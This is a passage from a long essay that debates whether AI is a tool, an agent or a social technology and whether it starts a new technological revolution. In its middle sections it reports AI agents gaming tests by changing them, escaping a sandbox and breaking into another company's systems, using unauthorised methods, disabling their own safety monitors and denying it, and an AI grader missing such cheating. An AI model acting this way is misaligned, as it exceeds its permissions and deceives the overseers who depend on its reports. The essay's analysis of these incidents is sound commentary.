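Language models then became very capable by predicting text that people had already written, a route that neither side had emphasised. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compares these models to forklifts. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, is much weaker than Liashchuk on his own but stronger than her when he drives a forklift. Strength in this sense belongs to the driver and the machine together. In the same way, a person or another program can use a language model's intelligence without the model having any goals.

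In the discussion under the post, Barak responded to Gwern's essay. He argued that training consists mostly of prediction on static data, though he didn't deny that agents are useful or that companies would build them. He put this stage at 99.9 percent of the computation for a model like GPT-3.5, with a light "adapter" added on top to make a useful chatbot. Training on this scale is practical because every next word in an enormous collection of text serves as a test with a known answer, so a developer can adjust the model trillions of times. Nobody could do that if the model had to act and wait for the result each time.

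If Barak is right, many agents with different goals can use the same forklift, which makes a world of competing agents more likely than one in which a single AI dominates. He doesn't claim that such a world would be safer.

Barak's account fits the rise of language models better than Gwern's argument about learning does. But a stage's share of computation doesn't measure how much it changes what a model does, and the last tenth of a percent turned a program that continues text into one that follows instructions. The figure also applies to the models of 2023. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, rewarding models for solving hard problems and for finishing tasks with software tools. Practice has therefore become a bigger part of how models improve, as Gwern expected, though they still start from an enormous amount of prediction.

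### Is agency the crux?

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, thinks that this old argument explains much of the present one. He suspects that sceptics who call AGI a technology aren't imagining something with full agency. He accepts that AGI is a technology, but only in the way that humans are animals, which is true but gives people the wrong expectations. Other technologies do harm through accidents, as when boilers explode, or through misuse, as when people spread misinformation on the internet. An AI that made its own plans to harm people would be a different sort of danger.

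Herd uses "full agency" to mean pursuing goals and choosing one's own subgoals, which might include stopping people from interfering. He regards agency as a matter of degree, so a saw, a chess program, a language model and a human have different amounts of it. He accepts Gwern's reasons for expecting agents and adds that breaking a problem into subgoals is a very good way to solve it. He says he would be far less worried if he turned out to be wrong and AI stayed short of full agency.

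One commenter had followed the debate since Karnofsky's critique and found the case for agents almost convincing until language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency". As far as the commenter could tell, no alignment theorist had predicted that a system could seem so intelligent yet do so little on its own initiative. The commenter would trust the theorists' warnings more if their model made good predictions.

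Another reader answered that language models have plenty of agency. They learned from text that agents wrote, they produce plans that nobody requested, and somebody who got access to one in June 2020 had connected it to a command line within weeks and tried to make it run by itself. Herd instead answered that, according to the argument, people will add agency to whatever they invent, and that they were already doing so.

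These replies defend different predictions. The commenter has a good case against the idea that high intelligence automatically brings goals, because the early language models were quite intelligent but showed little sign of having goals. That objection doesn't refute Herd's forecast about what people would build, but the forecast is rather too safe. He sets no date and allows that the advantage of agency might be huge or so tiny that people hardly use it, so it is hard to see what could have refuted him in the short run.

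### The predictions against the products

Eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, participants in the 2023 discussion tried to judge who had been right. One credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was "winning out in the end" because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

By late 2026, Gwern has clearly been proved right about the economics. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and xAI and Google made similar announcements. Agents now write software and carry out research tasks. According to 80,000 Hours'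 *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky himself works at Anthropic, which sells such agents.

Karnofsky was wrong about the default, but one of his technical claims, that calculation and execution are separable, has held up well. The harness carries out what the model proposes, and a developer can still insert a person between the two. Yudkowsky was right that companies would often choose not to do so. He was less right about what intelligence requires. He had argued that an AI would need goals to decide how to think, but language models got a long way by predicting text that people had selected.

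Yudkowsky and Soares now make a stronger claim, that companies can't keep AI a docile tool just by wanting to. Training rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating that nobody catches. Their example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025 that sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests, much like the shop's repair agent that deletes a failing test.

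Soares once used the example of a machine told to fill a cauldron to show how hard it is to give an AI a common-sense goal. The machine might flood the room to make sure the cauldron was full. A participant in the 2023 discussion was more hopeful because of ChatGPT, and pointed out that language models mostly understood what people meant and didn't go to such lengths. That was a fair observation about chatbots, but agents that work for hours and run into obstacles have turned out to be a harder test.

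### Agents that exceed their instructions

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular reports on cases in which its models acted without authorisation, evaded oversight or coordinated with one another (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). By mid-October it had listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The company rated two of the newest cases critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

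In the most serious incident, in July, models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes other agents that were trying to answer ordinary research questions. When the usual way of finding the information failed, some of them kept pursuing the goal with methods nobody had authorised, ignoring limits their developers had taken for granted.

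The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent took a routine instruction about messages as permission to switch off safety alerts, and another removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI couldn't say whether the models were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Excessive zeal would make this a version of the flooded room, while a tendency to evade monitoring would be close to Herd's example of a subgoal, stopping people from interfering.

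These cases also differ from those recorded earlier in the year. In June, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* included 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and hid something, but none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR inferred that routine monitoring could have caught them all, which would be harder to say now.

It is unclear how often any of this happens. OpenAI warns that individual reports don't reflect the frequency of such behaviour across its models (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*), and none of the six cases it published in September had significant consequences (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency*, 2026). But a handful of well-documented cases is enough to show that these products weren't tools, because they had effects that no user had decided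 on. The reports contain much less evidence that a model had lasting purposes of its own, since the agents were mostly trying to finish tasks people had given them.

They also give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about training. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's agents had earned rewards for cheating, because a scoring program that misses a cheat rewards it like any other success. Financiarul reports that in one of the critical cases, another AI model was grading the work and didn't consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. If Bengio is right, a company that chooses to build an agent can still get one with more initiative than it wanted.

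### Keeping AI a tool on purpose

None of this makes agents inevitable. In 2012 Karnofsky considered that people might build them to gain power over their rivals, and he proposed security measures to stop anyone from launching an unsafe one. Some readers of his critique found this naive, and one compared it to asking the world's scientists not to build the atomic bomb. Another pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a bomb big enough to crack the planet. That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because such a bomb would be useless to its owner, whereas people will pay for the work an agent does.

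The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that companies hold off on AGI until someone knows how to control it, and meanwhile build "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and that help with particular goals. By that definition a driverless car could be a tool, although nobody approves each turn of the wheel and Karnofsky's definition would make it an agent. Tegmark's version gives up less of the economic value that Gwern describes, because it lets a machine act alone within a narrow job. It also depends on people being able to tell whether a system is under control, and OpenAI took months to find some of its own cases.

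Microsoft has proposed limiting agents rather than replacing them. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that obeyed would still choose its own steps, but it would have stopped where many of OpenAI's agents looked for another way in.

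Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. An agent that follows the rule about failing will finish fewer tasks, because it gives up when it reaches a limit instead of finding a way around it. Customers and automated graders can count finished tasks far more easily than the times an agent rightly stopped.

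## The case that AI is a social technology

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern all argued in terms of tools and agents, even where they doubted that the boundary was sharp. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans think these terms mislead people about language models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that a language model is a means for people to use information that other people have gathered, and they compare it to libraries, print, markets and bureaucracies. They consider it a category error to look for an agent inside a language model.

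*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) explains the mechanics behind the library comparison. A prompt narrows a model's predictions to text that is likely to follow those words. The model also treats similar passages as alike, so it can respond sensibly to a request that nobody has written down. When someone asks a chatbot for a job application letter, the result draws on thousands of letters by earlier applicants, handbooks for job hunters, and the judgments of workers who rated the model's output. Researchers with access to a model and its training text can partly trace an answer to particular documents.

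A language model can help people find what others wrote, as a card catalogue does, but it can also rework that writing, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. This is why Farrell and colleagues also compare it to markets and bureaucracies, which turn scattered information from huge numbers of people into something new and usable, such as a price or official statistics.

This argument is not meant to belittle AI. In a 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik pointed out that a kitten is an intelligent agent but probably won't change the world much, whereas print changed it radically. She and her co-authors think language models might matter as much as print did, though they accept that a new cultural technology can also have limited effects.

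### What a summary leaves out

In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi developed the social half of the argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their central idea is the coarse-graining, a summary of something complicated that keeps some features and discards the rest. Macaques make a simple one by exchanging signals of submission. Each monkey can then tell roughly who would win a fight without remembering every past encounter. Societies of millions of people need summaries on a much larger scale, such as prices. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can use less flour without knowing about the drought that caused the increase.

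| Coarse-graining | What it keeps | What it loses | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price | How scarce a good is compared with demand, in one number | How people made the good, and harms that nobody pays for, such as carbon emissions | People who suffer from the pollution, whether or not they buy the good |
| A census category | Which group on a fixed list a person belongs to | Differences within each group, and anything the list has no box for | People who fit the list badly, when officials use it to share out money or services |
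| A language model's answer | Common patterns in the training text, fitted to the question | Rare cases, the original authors, and often any sign that the answer is a guess | People with unusual problems, and groups who seldom appear in the training text |

Summaries can also shift power, as grain grades did in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, where the grain was stored, then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain for the blend to qualify for a better grade, and kept the profit. The farmers who had sold them the good grain felt robbed, but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system was cheating them.

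Farrell and Shalizi expect this problem to be worse with AI. Farmers can dispute a grade of grain because its definition is written down, but nobody wrote down the categories a language model uses internally, and some may not match any human concept. A person could be worse off because of something a model ignored and be unable to say what it was.

The comparison doesn't fit all three equally well. The writer William Cullerne Bown objected that a market, unlike a language model, produces a single number. Farrell replied, in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, that bureaucracies produce classification systems, which people can use for many tasks, as they can a language model. That defends the comparison with bureaucracy well, but the comparison with markets less so. Prices also adjust whenever traders learn something, whereas developers update their largest models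 infrequently because training is so expensive.

### AI inside a bureaucracy

Farrell and Shalizi's discussion of government shows the practical value of this view most clearly. Some enthusiasts expect AI to replace officials who distort or ignore their leaders' orders with software that follows those orders exactly. Farrell and Shalizi answer that much of an official's work is choosing between goals that have no common scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the whole economy against getting help to the unemployed at once. A computer can find the best way to reach a goal if somebody supplies a measure of success, but it can't calculate how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, because that is a political choice.

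They are more hopeful about translation. The branches of the American armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Defense Department runs a programme to agree on common terms. Language models are very good at translating one branch's jargon into another's. But some differences in wording reflect differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation could hide these until an operation goes wrong.

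Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will simply strengthen the people at the top. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If the leaders start relying on reports compiled by a language model, the officials can have their staff write documents that make the model's summary flattering, so either side might gain the advantage.

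These questions are specific enough for researchers to study, unlike much of the argument about agency. But they don't depend on the claim that AI systems aren't agents. An AI agent with goals of its own could also mistranslate an order or believe a misleading document.

### Why people see intentions in markets and machines

Farrell and colleagues think people say that the markets are nervous, or that the tax office wants another form, because systems this large are hard to think about in any other way. Stories are one of the oldest ways of passing on information, and they have characters. The law encourages the habit of talking about systems as people by treating companies as persons for some purposes. Chatbots, which Farrell and colleagues call the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit, encourage it even more because they reply in the first person.

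According to the Templeton Foundation, Gopnik compares the usual story about AI to the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control. She prefers the story of stone soup, in which a stranger promises to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients.

Shalizi accepts that markets and bureaucracies tend to expand and draw in more of life. He calls this a "drive", because "agenda" and "purpose" sound too human for something that nobody planned. In their joint essay, he and Farrell deny that markets, bureaucracies or current AI systems have anything that could reasonably be called intentions.

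Whether people are making a mistake here depends on what an intention is. On Dennett's view, a thing has intentions if treating it as though it had goals predicts what it will do, and this often works for companies. An airline that loses its only competitor on a route will probably raise its fares, and "it wants to make money" is a good explanation. Farrell and Shalizi don't refute this view, and their comparison works better with a standard like Keshet's, which requires an agent to be able to treat its actions as its own.

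Evans, one of the four, has also moved away from the others on this point. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas write that a corporation or state "acts with collective agency that no individual member can fully control". If so, comparing AI to a corporation is no reason to deny that AI is an agent.

The 2025 article also concedes that an artificial system could one day explore the world, revise its beliefs and form new goals as people do, since human brains can. It says only that all existing systems were very far from this, and that making language models bigger wouldn't get them there.

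### Who answers for a chatbot

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, defends the simpler view that AI is a tool. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to Harari's claim that AI can take power away from people. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, which machines currently can't do. Margaryan warns that talk of agency passing to machines hides that it really goes to the people who design and control them.

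A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), illustrates the worry. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to another page on the site, they had to apply before travelling. The airline refused to pay.

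Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

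Rivers didn't have to decide what kind of thing a chatbot is. Calling it an "agent" doesn't necessarily free a company from liability, because in law an agent acts on behalf of another person or company, who usually has to answer for what the agent does. The further idea that the chatbot acted independently would have helped Air Canada.

Calling AI a tool can also hide the people responsible for what it does. If a hammer breaks a window, nobody blames the hammer's manufacturer. By the same reasoning, a developer whose AI agent breaks into another company's computers could blame the customer, who gave the agent a harmless task and never chose the break-in. Margaryan is right to ask who designed and controls a system, but people can ask this whether or not they consider the system a tool.

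In *A more interesting upside of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood argues that responsibility also limits which jobs AI can take over. In his view, important decisions need people who can disagree without being able to edit or delete one another. An AI system with no independent legal standing therefore can't replace a human reviewer or manager, however intelligent it is. Underwood doubts that countries will grant such standing to something that anyone can copy and paste. Harari, who asked the leaders at Davos about legal personhood for AI, is less sure that they will refuse.

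### Models that learn from results

The social technology view fits a model trained only to predict human text. But models can also learn by trial and error, from rewards for correct answers and finished tasks, and what they learn this way may not resemble anything a person wrote.

DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model released in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that a preliminary version, R1-Zero, learned to reason in many steps and check its own work purely from rewards, without training on worked examples.

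Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contains more questions, shifts of perspective and open disagreements than the output of ordinary chat models. Evans, who also worked on this study, regards it as evidence that models rediscover the value of debate when developers reward only accuracy. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because in one of the study's statistical analyses disagreement was associated with slightly more backtracking but had almost no direct link to accuracy.

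The authors' own work contains two replies. In 2025 Shalizi wrote that developers can deliberately shift a model away from the patterns in its training text, and that learning from human ratings already does this to some extent. The model still samples from a set of probabilities, but the probabilities are different. In 2026 he and Farrell added that the training process optimises but the finished model doesn't.

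Both points are correct, but anyone who makes them accepts much of the objection. Once rewards have shifted the probabilities, the model reflects what worked as well as summarising what people wrote. Markets are similar, because firms that misjudge costs go out of business. The comparison with markets therefore survives this objection better than the comparison with libraries.

Shalizi's claim that language models don't have goals, even in the way a thermostat does, is harder to defend. It may be true of a model on its own. But the shop's repair agent runs the tests, compares the results with the correct answers and keeps editing until they match, so it has a goal in at least the sense that a thermostat does. Shalizi would probably reply that the owner supplied the goal and the harness supplied the loop. In that case, the product as a whole, which is what companies sell, would still have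 a goal.

Evans has drawn a different conclusion from these developments. He still thinks intelligence is social, but he now accepts that AI systems can be agents. He, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect people to live among billions of AI agents, and they want institutions to govern those agents. A courtroom works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they think AI agents need similar roles. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

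### New names and new proofs

Farrell and colleagues also claim that language models are least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or new. Developers train models to do well on average, which tends to mean getting common cases right at the expense of unusual ones. A model may also give no warning when a situation is unfamiliar.

Philosophers had already asked whether a library could produce anything new. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) begins by defending the library view. A program that swaps names at random might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it means something, because the program took the name and grammar from sentences people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald then describe a harder case, in which a model invents a name for something it has just created. The name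 can't get its reference from the training text, since nobody there used it for that thing. They think the simplest explanation, at least for people who find a view like Dennett's plausible, is that the model intends to refer to it.

The mathematics of 2026 is a far more dramatic test. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a plane. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026). By November OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize if the solution withstands independent scrutiny. The company then released what it said were proofs of several hundred major problems, according to the newspaper column *Is AI going to kill math?*

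Some of the autumn's results overturned widely held assumptions. In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a basic problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size, a result the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In early December, as GeekRadar reported, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces.

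An accurate summary of what mathematicians had written would have given the wrong answer about Erdős's conjecture. So the results refute any version of the view in which models can only restate what people already know.

Gopnik gave a possible reply in October 2025, before these results. Cowen had objected that the article in *Science* ignored models that reason and prove theorems. Gopnik answered that such models find patterns in the steps people take to solve problems and reproduce those patterns elsewhere. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen thought they were already doing that in biology.

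Shalizi's other writing suggests a likely reply. Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls generative AI a "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". He would probably say that the models are applying mathematics' rich tradition of techniques on an enormous scale. In 2025, he noted that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could. He didn't know what the equivalent feats of language models might be, and added, "Maybe we'll find out."

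He also likes to retell a story that bears on agency. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had invented one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, but the computer for it hadn't arrived. They gathered Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each a card with one part of the program on it. The group proved theorems by following the cards, though the youngest child was nine and nobody had to understand the whole program.

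The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks that proving a theorem takes an agent with goals. It does less to defend the claim about novelty, because if combining old techniques means a proof isn't new, most human proofs aren't new either. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson* (2026) draws a more useful distinction between connecting ideas already in the literature and inventing a new concept, whose value may take a century to become clear. It is too early to judge the proofs of 2026 by that standard.

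AI models can also recover from mistakes more easily in mathematics than in most fields. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* explains the role of Lean, a programming language in which a proof either runs or doesn't. If it doesn't, the model can try again, so a model that is usually wrong about new problems can still find a correct proof.

Most of the decisions that worry Farrell and Shalizi have no such check. An official who gets a benefits claim that fits none of the usual cases can use it to work out what the policy is for. Software may instead apply the pattern it has learned, with high confidence, and the first person to notice the mistake may be the claimant who doesn't get paid.

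## Whether AI begins a new technological revolution

Farrell and his co-authors compare AI with print, markets and bureaucracies. Economists more often compare it with steam power and electricity, and they disagree about whether it begins a revolution of its own and how many revolutions there have been. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) counts AI as the third great transformation, after agriculture and industry. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks it may well be a fourth industrial revolution, after steam, electricity and computing. The economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s and places AI within the fifth.

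### How to divide history into revolutions

Perez (2017) argues in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* that people divide history into periods to learn something useful about the present, so they should explain what they are looking for. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee look at what machines replace. They see a long first machine age, in which machines replaced muscle, and a second now beginning, in which machines replace brainpower. In the 1920s, Nikolai Kondratiev looked instead at booms and busts and identified waves lasting 50 to 60 years. Joseph Schumpeter later linked each wave to particular technologies.

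Perez follows Schumpeter but pays more attention to how technologies spread than to growth figures. She defines a technological revolution as a cluster of related technologies, products and industries that can transform the whole economy and drive decades of development. It typically has a cheap input that almost every industry uses, such as coal in the railway age or microelectronics today. It also brings new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster and much cheaper. She calls the spread of each revolution through society a "great surge of development".

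| Surge | Start | New infrastructure | Investment bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1770s | Canals | Canals, 1790s |
| Steam and railways | 1830s | National railways and the telegraph | Railways, 1840s |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1870s | Railways across continents, steamships and ocean telegraph cables | Southern hemisphere, 1880s and 1890s |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1910s | Highways, airports, electricity and telephone networks | American shares, 1920s |
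| Information and communications | 1970s | The internet | Technology shares, 1990s, then easy credit, 2000s |

A surge begins with what Perez calls installation, which lasts 20 to 30 years or more. Investors pour money into the new technologies, companies compete to find out what works, and older industries collapse. Investors eventually put in too much, and a crash follows. The next stage is a "turning point", a recession of two to thirteen years or more in which governments usually regulate finance and try to steer investment. If they succeed, the technologies spread through the rest of the economy over the next two decades or so. Perez calls this period deployment, and it can produce a "golden age" like the boom after the Second World War.

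### Why Perez puts AI in the fifth surge

*What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) distinguishes a revolutionary technology, which can create some industries and destroy others, from a technological revolution. The latter needs a cluster of such technologies, so no single invention can produce one, however powerful.

Perez accepts that AI is almost certainly a revolutionary technology, but she thinks it may become the third leap of the existing information and communications revolution, after the microprocessor in the 1970s and the internet in the 1990s. Her reasons are that AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, and that all three help to mechanise mental work.

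Perez's closest parallel is plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the age of oil, cars and mass production, industry developed nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber. These replaced natural materials in everything from textiles to construction, made many skills obsolete and ruined the economies of several countries that exported the older materials. Perez still regards them as part of that age. Electricity lit cities, ran trams and let each factory machine have its own power supply, but electrical equipment and long-distance cables required cheap steel, so she likewise considers it part of the steel age.

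Dependence on older technology can't be the whole test, though. Cars needed steel too, and Perez counts the age of cars as a new revolution. A branch of one surge can also help define the next, as electricity did when its networks became part of the infrastructure of mass production. Perez thinks AI could likewise prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps combined with biotechnology and new materials. She dates the computer revolution from the microprocessor, although computers existed in the 1950s. Someone who dates revolutions from such forerunners could accept nearly all of her history and still say that the sixth has begun.

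A bigger problem for Perez is that the golden age of the fifth surge is late. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who has known her since 2005, has asked her from time to time when deployment would begin. She has consistently answered that the necessary financial correction hadn't happened yet, despite the crash in internet shares in the early 2000s and the housing crash later that decade. In 2025 she still expected a crash before the golden age, according to press coverage collected in *In the press* on her website.

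Perez blames the delay on governments' failure to bring finance under control. That fits her view that technology only offers possibilities, from which societies must choose. But if the turning point can last as long as politicians fail to act, timing gives little indication of whether the present AI investment boom belongs to the late fifth surge or the start of a sixth.

### The evidence for a sixth surge

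Some economists who use much the same theory have found signs of a new revolution. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* that AI's central ability, making predictions, differs from the computer's ability to calculate and the internet's ability to manage information. They also looked for changes that accompanied earlier revolutions, when new technologies spread beyond the industries that created them, brought in young companies and led to further inventions.

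They examined about 100,000 AI inventions that 23,915 companies and other organisations sought to patent between 2000 and 2016. The core computing, electronics and telecommunications industries accounted for about half of these inventions at the start of the period but only about 35 percent by the mid-2010s. The share of the 50 most active applicants fell from about half to less than 30 percent. By 2016, organisations founded since 2000 accounted for 55 percent.

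Applicants also seemed to invent more outside AI after they first sought an AI patent. The average applicant sought patents for 24.4 non-AI inventions in the three years before its first AI application and 43.6 in the three years after, a rise of 79 percent. Across the full sample, non-AI patenting typically grew by 5.9 percent in three years. However, a company expanding its research may start working on AI and many other things at the same time, and Damioli and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a proper comparison group.

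The data also end before language models became important. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies, as the theory predicts, but the largest models now cost so much to train that few newcomers can compete.

Perez could accept all of these figures, since plastics also spread far beyond the chemical industry. She would still ask for a new cheap input and a new infrastructure. A defender of the sixth surge might answer that AI makes some kinds of thinking cheap and that companies are building enormous data centres to supply it. But those data centres run on microprocessors and deliver their results over the internet, so Perez could count them as part of the fifth surge.

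### One long revolution

Farrell and Shalizi consider a much longer period, describing AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. They say the Singularity began then, using the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's term for a sudden transformation of human life by superintelligent machines.

Farrell and Shalizi argue that new machines were only part of what changed with industrialization. Large-scale industry also needed bureaucracies and markets to coordinate huge numbers of people. Schools and newspapers helped millions of people think of themselves as one public. Farrell and Shalizi complain that scholars who ask whether AI resembles steam or electricity have paid less attention to these institutions.

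Farrell and Shalizi place AI in a period broad enough to include both the steam engine and the internet, so we can learn little from their dating about how large AI's effects will be. It is more useful for deciding where to look for those effects, because it suggests that the important changes may be in how governments and companies work.

### General-purpose technologies

Many economists apply a simpler standard than Perez's, which is whether a technology is general-purpose, meaning that it spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a 2025 OECD paper by Calvino, Haerle and Liu, concludes that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, appears to meet all three criteria, though the evidence is still early. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says without reservation that AI meets them.

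Improvement is the easiest criterion to check. METR's tests show that models can now complete far longer programming tasks than the original ChatGPT could. *AI and the Economy* lists uses in medicine, finance, transport, manufacturing and education as evidence of breadth, although a list doesn't show how much each use matters.

There is also some evidence that AI leads to further inventions. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI led programmers to experiment more with unfamiliar software libraries (packages of ready-made code). They also combined libraries in ways that were new to them and to programmers generally. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence because AI made those discoveries itself.

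This criterion matters because it affects how long a technology keeps raising growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares a light bulb, a dynamo and a microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour while people were adopting it. Once everyone had one, output per hour stayed higher but grew at its old rate. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept prompting new products and ways of working. The microscope improved research itself. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, which is a good sign for productivity. In *Generative AI* (2026), they still describe great uncertainty about the timing and size of the economic effects.

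Being a general-purpose technology doesn't by itself make AI a new revolution. Computers and the internet are also general-purpose technologies, and Perez puts them in the same surge. Kishtainy counts revolutions differently because he defines an industrial revolution by a new general-purpose technology together with a new method of invention. He therefore counts electricity as the start of a second industrial revolution, while Perez treats it as a branch of the age of steel.

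### AI on the scale of farming or factories

Karnofsky wanted a term for effects much larger than these. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because "comparable" leaves a lot to judgment, he adds a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of these ways:

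- It can do everything human scientists would need to do, without their help, to develop another technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It drives the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

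In 2016 he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of this within 20 years.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, so it need not be conscious, match people at everything, or be an agent. For example, a surveillance system that officials control completely could qualify if it changed society enough.

People often confuse transformative AI with the popular idea of a "fourth industrial revolution", which Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* is usually much smaller. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history. They changed far more after the original industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either world war, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. AI could therefore matter as much as electricity and still not be transformative in Karnofsky's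 sense.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is still far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser's chart gives a sense of the scale, but measures like those it plots may not reveal a transformation until it is well under way.

### When "revolution" is too small a word

Karnofsky's definition still measures AI against earlier revolutions. Some critics think this comparison understates AI, even if its effects are equally large, because people did the deciding and inventing in every earlier revolution.

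*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) makes the argument about factories. Machines took over heavy work and then routine tasks, but people still had to interpret vague goals, break them into jobs and negotiate when plans conflicted. People kept this role through four industrial revolutions because machines, however good at calculation, couldn't do such open-ended work. AI agents are beginning to do some of it, though not yet reliably enough for industry to leave them unsupervised.

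*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the point to the whole economy. Earlier technologies made people more efficient or automated particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, but AI may come to compete with people in nearly all mental work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they may be completely right about how slowly AI will spread. It argues that even a slow change can be a new kind of change, because earlier technologies complemented human thought and AI emulates it. Harari makes a version of the same argument when he describes AI as a knife that chooses what to cut.

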